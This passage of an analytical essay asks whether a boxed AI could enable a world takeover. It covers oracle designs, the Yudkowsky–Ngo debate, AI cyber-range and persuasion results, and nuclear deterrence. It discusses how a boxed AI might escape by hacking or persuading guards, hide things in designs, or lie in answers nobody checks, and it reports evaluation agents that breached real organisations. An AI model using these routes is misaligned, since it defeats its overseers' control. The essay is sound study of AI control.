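The safety result depends on the assumptions that the true description of the world is among the models BoMAI considers, that accurate but dangerous models need more memory than the true one, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that the room does not leak. The result covers only BoMAI's eventual behavior. For the early period, the paper argues informally that BoMAI would learn that opening the door ends its rewards, and would learn this well before it knew enough about the outside world to make plans there. Nobody could run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the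 whole world along with many alternatives. The paper calls it "wildly intractable" and offers it as a guide for practical systems that might come later.

### Whether a plan for taking over the world fits

A takeover plan is long and open-ended, and nobody can score it until somebody has tried it.

The counterfactual oracle could produce a long enough answer, but it learns only from cases in which nobody reads the plan, and people can't carry out a plan they haven't read. Machines could carry it out automatically, but then the AI would be acting on the world without anyone deciding to let it, and it would no longer be boxed. Or the operators could write the plan themselves and ask the oracle how likely it is to work. For the score to mean anything, they would have to go to war whenever the answer was erased before anyone read it, even if it said they would certainly lose.

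Parts of the plan fit much better. Armstrong and O'Rourke use share prices as an example, and picking stocks was half of the job the commenter had in mind. But the oracle would be predicting prices in a market where nobody had seen its predictions, and someone trading on them to make $1 trillion would move prices a good deal. An automatic system could also test a weapon design in a simulator without showing it to anyone, although the oracle would then be designing weapons that work in the simulator, not necessarily in reality.

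The low-bandwidth oracle can't transmit a plan, but it could choose among 1,000 plans that people had written. That choice takes about ten bits, which could be very valuable if one of the plans would work and nobody knew which. But the operators could only reward the choice after the war, and the choice would help determine who won. For research funding, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the recommended project and a random one, then rewarding the oracle for the difference in results. That method wouldn't work here, because nobody can try two ways of conquering the same world and compare the results.

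BoMAI could write a plan of any reasonable length, and its operator would grade it before leaving the room, based on how convincing it was. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, this rewards BoMAI for being correct only as far as the operator can recognise correctness. They don't consider this dangerous, because people can learn from a bad answer, ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal and gradually become better judges. That seems reasonable for cancer research, but it is much less reassuring for a takeover plan, where the operators might discover their mistake halfway through a war with several nuclear powers. This leaves open how well they could check the plan beforehand.

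Checking a sample of the AI's answers wouldn't solve this. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests asking only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and then checking perhaps a thousand random replies. If all were right, the operators could be fairly confident that at most about one in 300 of the rest was wrong. But people couldn't work out the takeover plan themselves, or they wouldn't need the AI. A misaligned AI could presumably recognise that nobody would check the plan, and be dishonest only in that answer.

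So these designs are better suited to the stock-picker than to an AI that plans the whole campaign. They can supply predictions, choices among known options, and designs that somebody can test in advance. The operators would have to work out the rest.

### An oracle that only proves theorems

Arbital describes a dialogue in which Alice keeps tightening an AI's box and Bob keeps finding holes in it. Alice puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob worries that the AI could manipulate the radio waves or the people listening. Alice cuts the output to a few bits, sent at a fixed time, and proposes asking it which of two policies is more likely to get the world out of danger from AI. Bob replies that a hostile AI could name the policy more likely to produce another hostile AI. Even a one-bit answer can therefore do a lot of damage if people trust it on an important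 question.

Alice's final version tries to prove theorems that people have chosen in advance. The theorems are in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation for mathematics. A separate program checks the proof, outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and discards the proof. Bob agrees that this might work. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, and the guarantee depends only on a very small piece of software, according to a lecture from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi. If that software has no bugs, a misaligned superintelligence can't get a false theorem past it and can only withhold proofs of true ones.

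Nobody knows how to save the world with such a machine. Alice suggests it could advance mathematics by more than two hundred years. Bob, who works on alignment at Yudkowsky's institute, says his field would be perhaps a week or a month ahead if it had always had one, because researchers there spend most of their time working out which theorems they want. The machine would be more useful if it could suggest theorems or outline an AI design, but then it could send people detailed messages of its own choosing, and might hide something in the design that lets it take over. Bob is describing one institute's work, and other approaches to alignment might have more use for proofs.

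*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* (azsantosk, 2022), a LessWrong post, quotes Yudkowsky telling Ngo that if a machine-readable proof could save the world, he "would pivot there!" Yudkowsky doubted that one could, but would be delighted to be wrong. He thought it might be a lot easier to build a superhuman theorem-prover that doesn't pursue goals in the world than to build other powerful AIs safely.

### Extracting a design from yes-or-no answers

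*pivotal acts using an unaligned agi*, another LessWrong post, describes a method meant to get more out of this sort of box. The operators write a mathematical specification of a device and ask a long series of yes-or-no questions. They ask whether there is a design shorter than n bits that meets the specification, then whether one of the shortest designs begins with 0, then whether one begins with 00, and so on until they have the whole file.

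A "yes" is easy to check, because the AI can show the design to the checking program inside the box, but a "no" is harder, because it means that none of an enormous number of possible designs will work. The post relies on *interactive proofs* to check a "no". The checker asks the AI partly random questions until the answer is almost certainly right, without trusting the AI. Computer scientists have proved that such a checker can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

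If the operators always ask for the shortest design, and for the first in alphabetical order if several tie, only one file can be correct. They could obtain a one-megabyte file in about 8 million questions without letting the AI choose any of its contents. This avoids the main limitation of the low-bandwidth oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke limit message length to restrict how much the AI can choose, and here it can choose only whether to answer. If the operators give up the first time it doesn't answer, it can choose among about 8 million places to stop, which is about 23 bits of choice. If they keep changing their questions after each silence, it has far more influence over what they build. The post's author thinks this could be a fatal problem, and suggests trying several AIs or committing in advance to a strategy for asking questions.

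The specification is a more basic difficulty. The VIASM lecture warns that a proof can pass every check and still prove the wrong theorem if the formal statement doesn't match what people meant. The alphabetically first design might also be dangerous by accident, even though the AI didn't pick it. The author hopes that somebody could specify nanotechnology mathematically, but claims no expertise on how hard that would be. A plan for taking over the world looks much harder to specify, since it would have to describe governments, armies and the people in them, and define what counts as winning.

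### The claim that there is no weak pivotal act

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Safe but useless*, compares the general problem to making safety scissors. Scissors that can cut paper can still do some damage, and wrapping the blades in foam rubber makes them safe but unable to cut paper. His model of a perfectly safe and useless agent is a rock.

In the takeover proposal, the AI's answers have to help the operators defeat people who are trying hard to stop them, so acting on those answers must have very large effects. If a misaligned AI has much freedom in choosing the answers, it can aim for large effects of its own. Taking away that freedom makes the AI safer, but usually also makes its answers useless for the takeover.

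In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says nobody in his community has named a "pivotal weak act" because none exists. Such an act would use an AI weak enough to be safe without special precautions, but would still stop everybody else from destroying the world a year later. The operators' rivals are roughly as capable as the operators and don't want to be stopped, so the operators need an AI that can do things they can't do themselves. He thinks an AI with enough of those abilities is dangerous if misaligned.

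This is a strong argument against relying on a weak AI, but it isn't a proof, and it doesn't fully cover boxed AIs. A boxed theorem-prover could be a superintelligence, since the checker would make it safe however capable it was. The failure to find a pivotal use for such a machine is some evidence that none exists, though perhaps not much. Yudkowsky says that all the pivotal acts he knows of are too extreme for polite discussion, so people who had thought of another might well keep it to themselves.

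Critch accepts the claim about weak acts, and in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he gives it as his main reason for opposing unilateral acts.

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* tries to provide a counterexample by proposing to use a theorem-proving AI to make at least $100 billion, for example in finance or materials science, and to find flaws in other people's software. The money would pay for an international intelligence agency that looks for dangerous AI research and builds support for a ban. One commenter replied that these are two plans, one for making a lot of money and one for saving the world with a lot of money. The author agreed, and added that someone very rich could start on the second plan immediately. The post puts the CIA's budget at $15 billion a year, which a top billionaire could match for many years. The AI is therefore hardly needed unless money alone wouldn't make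 the agency work, in which case the AI would have to contribute something else.

A counterexample would need a question that people can't answer without the AI, but whose answer they can check before they act on it. The question would have to leave a misaligned AI almost no choice about what to say. Acting on the answer would also have to stop everyone else from building a lethal AI for long enough to matter.

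Codebreaking comes fairly close to being a pivotal use of a boxed AI. Some widely used encryption depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a number several hundred digits long. There is only one right answer, so the AI can't hide anything in it, and anyone can check it by multiplying. An intelligence agency would pay a great deal for a box that produced such answers. But reading other people's messages doesn't by itself stop them from training an AI, and *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi* lists codebreaking among uses that are clearly possible but probably not pivotal.

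## Could an AI have the useful skills without the skills to escape?

A box loose enough to let out a takeover plan might contain an AI only if the AI lacks the skills to escape. Premise 1 therefore depends on there being an AI that can enable a takeover but can't escape.

### How long the gap would last

The commenter expected that an AI would be able to take over the world before it could escape its box, while the post's author thought nobody could box an AI that capable. Both views depend on how quickly AIs improve.

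If the commenter has the order right, how much time the operators have depends on how much more skill an escape takes and how fast AIs acquire it. Measurements of hacking ability give some idea of the pace. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, estimates how long a human expert would need for the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), and two newer models then did much better than the revised trend predicted.

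If escaping required tasks eight times as long as those required for a takeover, AIs would need three doublings to close the gap. That would take two years at the first rate and about fourteen months at the second. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody knows how big the gap is, and the length of hacking tasks doesn't measure the ability to take over the world. But they show that a gap in skill may not leave much time to use the AI before it could escape.

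It might leave none in an intelligence explosion, which is roughly what the post's author expected. Yudkowsky's forecast was a little less abrupt. In comments on his debate with Ngo, he told Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds work on AI risk, that AIs might first get better through more computing power and training, in a "slide" lasting months or even a couple of years. After that he expected a runaway improvement that would not take years.

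Yudkowsky also expected the dangerous systems to have something like a dial that makes them more capable. MuZero, for example, can search further ahead if somebody gives it more computing power, which wasn't true of GPT-3. If the boxed AI had a dial, it could gain the skills to escape when an operator turned the dial up, and operators who were losing a war would be very tempted to do that.

The author's view doesn't depend only on how fast an AI becomes clever, because one that could outwit every government could presumably outwit its own guards even if it had improved slowly. With the stock-picker, the owner would do the outwitting. The commenter's gap is therefore most plausible for an AI like the stock-picker, which is extremely good at a few things and bad at everything else.

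### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky and Ngo argued at length in September 2021 about whether such an AI is likely. Ngo suggested that an AI trained to prove theorems might become far better than any human at proving them without having goals in the real world. He thought the same might be true of some scientific work.

Yudkowsky answered by comparing this to building a system that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones, which is very hard. The builders might get it to *refuse* to drive blue cars, but just leaving blue cars out of its training wouldn't make it unable to drive them.

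Yudkowsky thinks the skills an AI needs for science would probably also work for conquest, even though the two look very different. His argument is roughly that solving a hard problem requires searching through many possible actions for the ones whose results score well, whether the problem is designing a machine or deceiving a guard. Hard problems break up into many smaller ones, and training is likely to find a general method that works on all of them before it finds a separate trick for each. The general method then also works on problems that nobody trained the system to solve.

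His example is human beings. Evolution selected our ancestors for skills like chipping flint handaxes and scheming against each other. It never selected for the ability to build nuclear power plants, but the brains it produced can build them.

Ngo also asked about an AI that only writes plans for hypothetical situations and doesn't care whether anyone carries them out. Yudkowsky thought it would be somewhat safer, if anybody could build it. But somebody could describe the real world to it as the hypothetical situation, and it would be doing nearly all the work of an AI that wanted to act. In his view, the danger comes from a search powerful enough to find the plan, whoever carries it out.

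Yudkowsky presented this as an argument about what developers will probably build first. He said his model of intelligence rules out very little, and that someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build many kinds of strange and limited minds. He admitted that he wasn't sure he could explain how he knew that the skills come together. He argued that people who don't know how a skill works will tend to underestimate what it has in common with other skills.

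Ngo pointed out the opposite bias too, that people who don't know how skills work may lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed. Someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, or of the separate parts of the brain that serve them, might assume that anything able to see could also hear. So we can't use our ignorance about intelligence to tell which of the two is making the mistake.

### Ngo's replies

Ngo thought the human example was misleading because evolution selected people for seeking power far more directly than anyone would select a scientific AI. Our ancestors lived in a harsh physical environment and in groups that rewarded those who gained status. They also passed on very little knowledge through their genes, so every child had to learn almost everything from scratch, which favoured brains that could learn anything. An AI trained on mathematics or on results from a particle collider faces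 none of these pressures. Ngo expected such an AI to become superhuman at understanding the world before it became superhuman at gaining power.

Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He agreed that an AI about as clever as an ordinary person, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level. He also broadly agreed that it is easier to build an AI that is brilliant at science than one that is brilliant at world conquest, but he thought people would always overestimate how good at science they could make an AI without also making it brilliant at conquest.

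He also objected that an AI that carries few skills over from one subject to another would carry over less of its good behaviour too. Developers might train it to obey on easy problems where they can check what it does, and then find that it doesn't obey when designing nanomachines. It would also need huge amounts of training data, which would be hard to get for nanotechnology because experiments are slow and nobody can simulate everything accurately. These are good reasons to doubt that narrowness makes an AI trustworthy, but they matter less if the AI is in a box and can't do much to act on its bad intentions.

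Ngo also suggested that acting coherently for a long time is a separate skill. He imagined an AI trained on experiments that last a few hours or days. It might be excellent at them but lose track of what it was doing if it ran for a month, because its training had never rewarded a longer memory. Such an AI could hardly carry out a long escape plan.

Yudkowsky considered a short attention span an obvious but insufficient precaution. He recalled that the language model Transformer-XL was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) but then worked on stretches of about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by this tenfold increase, and Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised by a hundredfold one.

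In practice, developers have been trying to lengthen the span. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a simulated company network in 2026, the median successful run lasted 42.6 hours, as Help Net Security reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Ngo may still be right that a builder could leave this skill out. But the boxed AI would then have to produce a takeover plan, or its share of one, in short bursts of thought that its operators would have to piece together.

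Ngo also wondered whether training could get an AI to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would use the answer. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing nanomachines is lethal if it spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators, because that is plenty of time to work out a way.

### Designing machines without understanding people

The most useful kind of narrow AI to box would be brilliant at engineering but hopeless with people. Yudkowsky considered whether an AI could design nanosystems without being superhuman at understanding and manipulating humans, and answered "Perhaps, but not by default". He said that this involved several subproblems he didn't know how to solve, and that it wasn't the easiest way to get an AI that could build nanotechnology.

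Beavers build good dams without understanding much else. Yudkowsky asked whether an AI might likewise design nanomachines with a collection of specialised abilities and no general one. He counted this among the more plausible lucky breaks that people could name in advance, but he didn't expect it. No animal makes itself iron claws, though they would be useful, because that takes a long chain of unfamiliar steps, and he suspected that nanotechnology does too.

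AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a better example. It solved a famous scientific problem with little or no general intelligence, and Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't have predicted that. Ngo asked what makes nanotechnology so different from protein folding. Yudkowsky said that if nothing did, people could perhaps design nanomachines with a successor to AlphaFold that was just as safe. But he thought designing nanomachines needed a kind of imagination that protein folding doesn't, because the designer has to work out what will happen in situations it has never seen.

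A reader of the debate pointed out that some people are exceptionally good at technical invention and well below average at influencing others, so the two abilities may not be the same thing. Another reader replied that such people often learn to handle others when they need to, using the general intelligence they would use to fix a car. An AI would presumably do this whenever it was useful. The second reader went through some ways to prevent it:

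- Developers could remove the part of the AI that models people, but its general ability to learn might build a new one.
- They could keep it from finding out that people exist, but information leaks, and it isn't clear what such an AI could do that would matter.
- They could build a detector that makes the AI drop any thought about manipulating someone. The reader thought this the most promising, but had no idea how to build a detector that always works.

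An AI that understood engineering but not people would plot openly if it wanted to harm its operators, because it wouldn't know to hide this. Yudkowsky wasn't much comforted, because he expected developers to train the AI until the visible plotting stopped. He predicted that they would eventually find a fix that passed every test, then failed when the AI faced harder problems and could do real damage. Another commenter thought most alignment researchers would disagree, since they don't expect a carefully tested fix to fail so suddenly. In a box, an AI that plots openly is much less of a threat than one that hides its plans, so premise 1 is probably strongest for an AI that doesn't understand people.

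The thread's stock-picker is only a partial example of an AI with useful skills but not the skills to escape. Designing a missile or a warhead mostly takes physics and chemistry, but a share's price depends on what people will pay for it, so an AI that was very good at picking stocks would have to predict people, at least as a crowd. It might manage this from price records alone, as trading programs do, without learning anything that would help it talk to a guard. No one knows whether that would be enough to make $1 trillion.

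Other technology might require more skills. One commenter doubted that an AI could design the machines for a pivotal act without thinking about minds at all. Another thought it might be much harder to make nanomachines seek out computer chips than to make them spread blindly.

### What developers have built

Eric Drexler, whose books are the source of most of these ideas about nanotechnology, has argued for a future of many specialised AI services. *Book Review* (2019), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex about his *Reframing Superintelligence*, explains the reasoning. Evolution had to fit writing books, inventing technology and planning strategy into the same brain, along with goals and drives, but engineers don't have to combine them. In 2019 Google Translate and the Go-playing program AlphaGo were separate systems, and nobody had any reason to merge them. According to the post, assuming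 that somebody will merge them is closer to anthropomorphism than to an understanding of intelligence.

Since then, though, the leading companies have mostly worked on general models. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that the most advanced systems beat PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. They also succeeded more than 40% of the time on software tasks that take a person an hour, up from under 5% two years earlier. In the laboratory, language models helped novices with hard practical tasks and were significantly better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments, as Transformer reported in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

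AISI compared these systems with people, not with specialised programs, so its results don't show that general models do better science than narrow ones. AlphaFold 2 shows what a narrow system can do when there is plenty of data and a clear right answer. General models are better at work that involves reading, planning, troubleshooting and explaining, and a takeover would need a lot of that work.

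None of this shows that it's impossible to build a narrow AI that could enable a takeover. Companies presumably make general models because one product that does everything is easier to sell. But because the best available AIs are general, operators couldn't just put one of them in a box. They would have to build a narrower one, probably without training it on human writing. Yudkowsky gave predicting human writing as an obvious example of training that teaches an AI how people think about one another. Without it, the operators would be giving up the quickest known way to make a capable AI while their rivals continued to use it.

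### Hacking

General models have become much better at cybersecurity, a skill that could help an AI escape. They could complete under 9% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. In 2025, a model also completed, for the first time, a task meant for an expert with up to ten years' experience.

AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of these, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. It is small and weakly defended, as Infosecurity Magazine notes in *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on it in April 2026. In results published in May, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 out of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 out of 10, though with so few attempts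 the difference could be partly luck. Mythos Preview also completed a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in 3 out of 10 attempts, which no model had managed before.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in the company's safety rules. A model at this level can develop new attack strategies against protected targets and carry them out independently.

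AISI then tested Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a much harder range called Zero Energy. AISI had spent five months building it with help from a security company. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, helped review the design. The range was the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. It was well protected, and unlike in earlier ranges, AISI hadn't deliberately planted a way in. The models had a computer with access to the network but no passwords for its protected systems. AISI told them to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no other guidance.

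GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both Astra models did original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this on its earlier ranges. It said the results supported the view that both models had reached OpenAI's Critical level.

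The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network, some standard protections were off for technical reasons, and the network was small. The National Cyber Security Centre said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But AISI thought that larger budgets or better supporting software could improve the models' results.

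Breaking into a network is also different from breaking out of a box. The models started with a connection and a set of hacking tools, but a well-designed box has no connection to exploit. Hacking would help an AI most if its box were mainly software. In the sort of sealed room that Cohen and colleagues describe, hacking would be of little use unless someone had made a mistake with the hardware.

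The results fit Yudkowsky's comparison fairly well. An AI that can find software flaws and repair them has most of what it needs to exploit them, so these skills are about as close as driving red cars and driving blue cars. AISI had switched off the safeguards that stop the public versions from helping with attacks. These safeguards are meant to make a model refuse to help, but they don't remove the ability, and a misaligned AI inside a box might not cooperate with them.

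The Zero Energy results also suggest that it would be hard to stop at a model that has the useful skills but can't escape. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI is probably as good at forecasting this as anyone, yet the models solved it the first time it was used. The success rate went from 0% to 100% between an older model and a newer one. If the ability to escape arrives in the same way, operators might test one model, find that it can't get out, and then lose control of the next.

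AISI has also tested some of the skills an AI would need to survive outside its box. In two years, models' success rate on its tests of self-replication (copying themselves onto other computers) rose from under 5% to over 60%. As of December 2025, AISI thought models were unlikely to manage this in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. It also had no evidence of any model trying to self-replicate spontaneously.

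### Talking to the guards

An AI that can't hack its way out might persuade somebody to release it. In 2002 Yudkowsky tried to show this was possible by playing the AI in text conversations with volunteers, who played the guard and had agreed to talk for at least two hours. The first two guards both let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. He never published the transcripts, so other people can't tell what persuaded the guards, and five games between humans are not much evidence about AI.

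We now have far better evidence about how persuasive AI is, though not about boxed AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. These conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average and could win up to £1,000.

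The AI moved people's opinions by 4.6 points more than the elite debaters did, 5.6 points more than the tournament winners and 8.2 points more than ordinary people. After eight hours of coaching with the same AI, the debaters did a little better but still lost by 4.1 points. No individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

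In another experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage depended on writing more, and faster, than the debaters. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across the groups the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. The operators of a box could easily impose the same limits by delaying the AI's messages and keeping them short. The AI would then be only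 about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, but it would still be risky to leave it alone with a tired guard.

Guards could be harder or easier to persuade than the people in the experiments. Participants risked nothing by changing their minds about a policy, whereas a guard who releases the AI may be ending the world and presumably knows it. Guards can also have training, strict rules and colleagues who must agree. But they may talk to the AI for months, not 14 minutes, and an AI that is helping them win a war can offer them a lot. Among people whom the researchers contacted again between five and ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is less reassuring for boxing than for elections, because a guard only has to stay persuaded long enough to release the AI.

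The AIs in these experiments were ordinary general models, such as Claude and ChatGPT, and so were the ones that solved Zero Energy. By the end of 2026, general models could out-argue champions and break into a hardened network, but nobody had used one to conquer even a small country. The comparison is rough, because there is no good test of whether an AI could enable a takeover. Still, the commenter's order looks wrong for general models, because the skills that would help with an escape have arrived first, or have at least come a long way. This is much weaker evidence about a narrow AI that designs weapons and was never trained on text, because nobody seems to have built one.

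### Agents that reached real systems

In 2026, some AI agents also escaped from test environments and got into other people's computers. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, described the break-in in an investigation published in August. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

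Anthropic's evaluation environments were misconfigured. So was AISI's Zero Energy range, where a mistake in a router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, although they stayed inside the simulation. A misconfigured environment can show what an AI may do when somebody has left a way out, but not that the AI could have escaped without one. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, so that case is somewhat more worrying. But all of these were hacking tests, in which developers deliberately gave the agents tools and something to attack. A box for a takeover-enabling AI would have neither, and its builders would be trying to contain the AI rather than test how well it attacks.

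Still, people have to build that box too. Anthropic and AISI both know a lot about what these models can do, and both made mistakes in setting up their tests. AISI made its mistake after spending five months on a network whose design outside experts had helped review. The operators in the takeover proposal might have only a few months for everything, including building the box, before somebody else built an AI that could escape without help.

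## Would a boxed AI's answers be enough to take over the world?

A boxed AI can give its operators only information, such as designs, forecasts, strategic advice, software and tips on what to buy and sell. It can't supply factories, refined uranium, soldiers or extra time. Premise 2 therefore depends on whether the operators could turn that information into a *decisive strategic advantage*, Nick Bostrom's term for a lead in technology or power large enough to achieve complete world domination.

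Sam Winter-Levy, who works on AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that the term is too vague because it conflates several things. A group might know how to build a superior weapon but not have built it. It might have the weapon but not dare to use it, or use it and win but then find that people don't obey. A boxed AI would mostly help a group learn how to build the weapon.

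### Uranium and factories

The post's author told the commenter that weapon designs are no use, because uranium and industrial capacity are the bottleneck. The accounts of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, bear this out. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives its spending up to the end of 1945, in the money of the time:

| Where the money went | $ million | Share |
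|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos (weapon design) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

If a boxed AI had done all of the Manhattan Project's research for free, including all the work at Los Alamos, the project would have cost about 8% less.

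Better knowledge might have saved more at Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project built two huge uranium plants that used different methods, partly because nobody could be sure in advance which would work. Each plant cost about half a billion dollars, so an adviser who could have told the project in 1942 that it needed only one might have saved it a quarter of its budget. Know-how can therefore replace some capital, but most of the project's cost would have remained.

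The commenter replied that people refined uranium in the 1940s without nanobots. That's true, and it was fairly cheap by the standards of a world war. Brookings estimates that the Manhattan Project had cost $20 billion in 1996 dollars by August 1945, less than a third of what the United States spent on tanks and about 0.6% of what it spent on the whole war. The commenter's $1 trillion would pay for more than twenty such projects at today's prices.

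But the Manhattan Project also had the backing of a wartime government that could take land, direct supplies and keep secrets. It still took about three years, at least a year longer than Yudkowsky expects the first builders of AGI to have. Intelligence agencies around the world would also notice a private group refining uranium for weapons, and they probably wouldn't let it finish.

A state that already has nuclear weapons wouldn't face these obstacles, but it wouldn't need the design either. Most people who lack a design also lack the plants to make use of one, so the second skill of the commenter's imagined AI, designing nuclear weapons, would be surprisingly unhelpful.

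### The American monopoly

Only the United States had nuclear weapons between 1945 and August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. If nuclear weapons and a large economy were enough to take over the world, the United States could have done it then.

Winter-Levy says American leaders held back from an unprovoked nuclear attack on the Soviet Union because they didn't think the public would tolerate it, and because they didn't want another war or the reputation of having started one. His interviewer saw this as an example of a country that had something like a decisive strategic advantage and didn't use it.

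It's not clear that the United States had one, though. By the end of August 1945 the Manhattan Project had produced four devices and used three of them. The United States still had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and the Soviet Union had an enormous army in Europe. The United States could have destroyed several Soviet cities with a few bombs, but it couldn't have used them to occupy a country that large.

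If American leaders could have conquered the world but didn't want to, then operators who believe that everybody will otherwise die might well do it. If those leaders couldn't have done it, the operators' determination wouldn't help. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the size of the arsenal suggests that the United States lacked the means as well as the will for most of those four years.

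The US nuclear monopoly is also a discouraging precedent for pivotal acts. The equivalent act in 1945 would have been to stop anyone else from building a bomb. The United States had the only nuclear weapons and the strongest economy in the world, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building one.

### North Korea, Israel and a trillion dollars

The post's author thought North Korea's leader had "basically those resources", meaning the commenter's trillion dollars and a working missile, but this is wrong about the money. Winter-Levy writes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power. Their combined output is above $30 trillion a year, so North Korea's must be roughly $30 billion. A trillion dollars is more than thirty years of North Korea's output.

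The example still works, because more money wouldn't have solved North Korea's problem. The political scientist James Fearon explains why in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues from the research organisation RAND. Before nuclear weapons, a country's safety depended on the size of its army and economy. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's, so without a strong ally it would have been nearly helpless against either. Now its missiles make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, with thousands more warheads, can't make North Korea give up its own.

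Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker side can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome, and most governments care more about their own survival than anyone else cares about removing them. Anyone trying to take over the world has to win this auction against every nuclear power, each defending its own existence.

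The author also mentioned Israel, which most observers believe has nuclear weapons. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* notes that Iran and its allies have repeatedly attacked Israel anyway, aiming missiles and drones at its cities and even at nuclear facilities. India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, fought their most serious conflict of the century in May 2025. If nuclear weapons don't reliably stop other countries from attacking, they will hardly make those countries obey.

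The commenter's trillion dollars would also match only about one year of American military spending. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, including about $1 trillion by the United States. The American military also already has bases, ships and well over a million trained people. Winter-Levy mentions talk of spending around $3.5 trillion over twenty years, more than three times the commenter's fortune, on a missile shield that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, though not Russia's.

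The operators would also have to make the trillion dollars first. A LessWrong commenter with experience of building hardware thought an AI could do well on the stock market, and cited the Medallion fund, which by their figures returned an average of 70% a year from 1994 to 2014. At that rate it takes almost nine years to turn $10 billion into $1 trillion, and thirteen to get there from $1 billion. A superhuman stock-picker might beat the Medallion fund, but to turn $10 billion into $1 trillion in two years, it would have to multiply the money by ten each year, in markets that react to large trades.

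### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

The commenter wanted only two skills from the AI. A more capable boxed AI might instead help its operators by making other countries' nuclear weapons useless.

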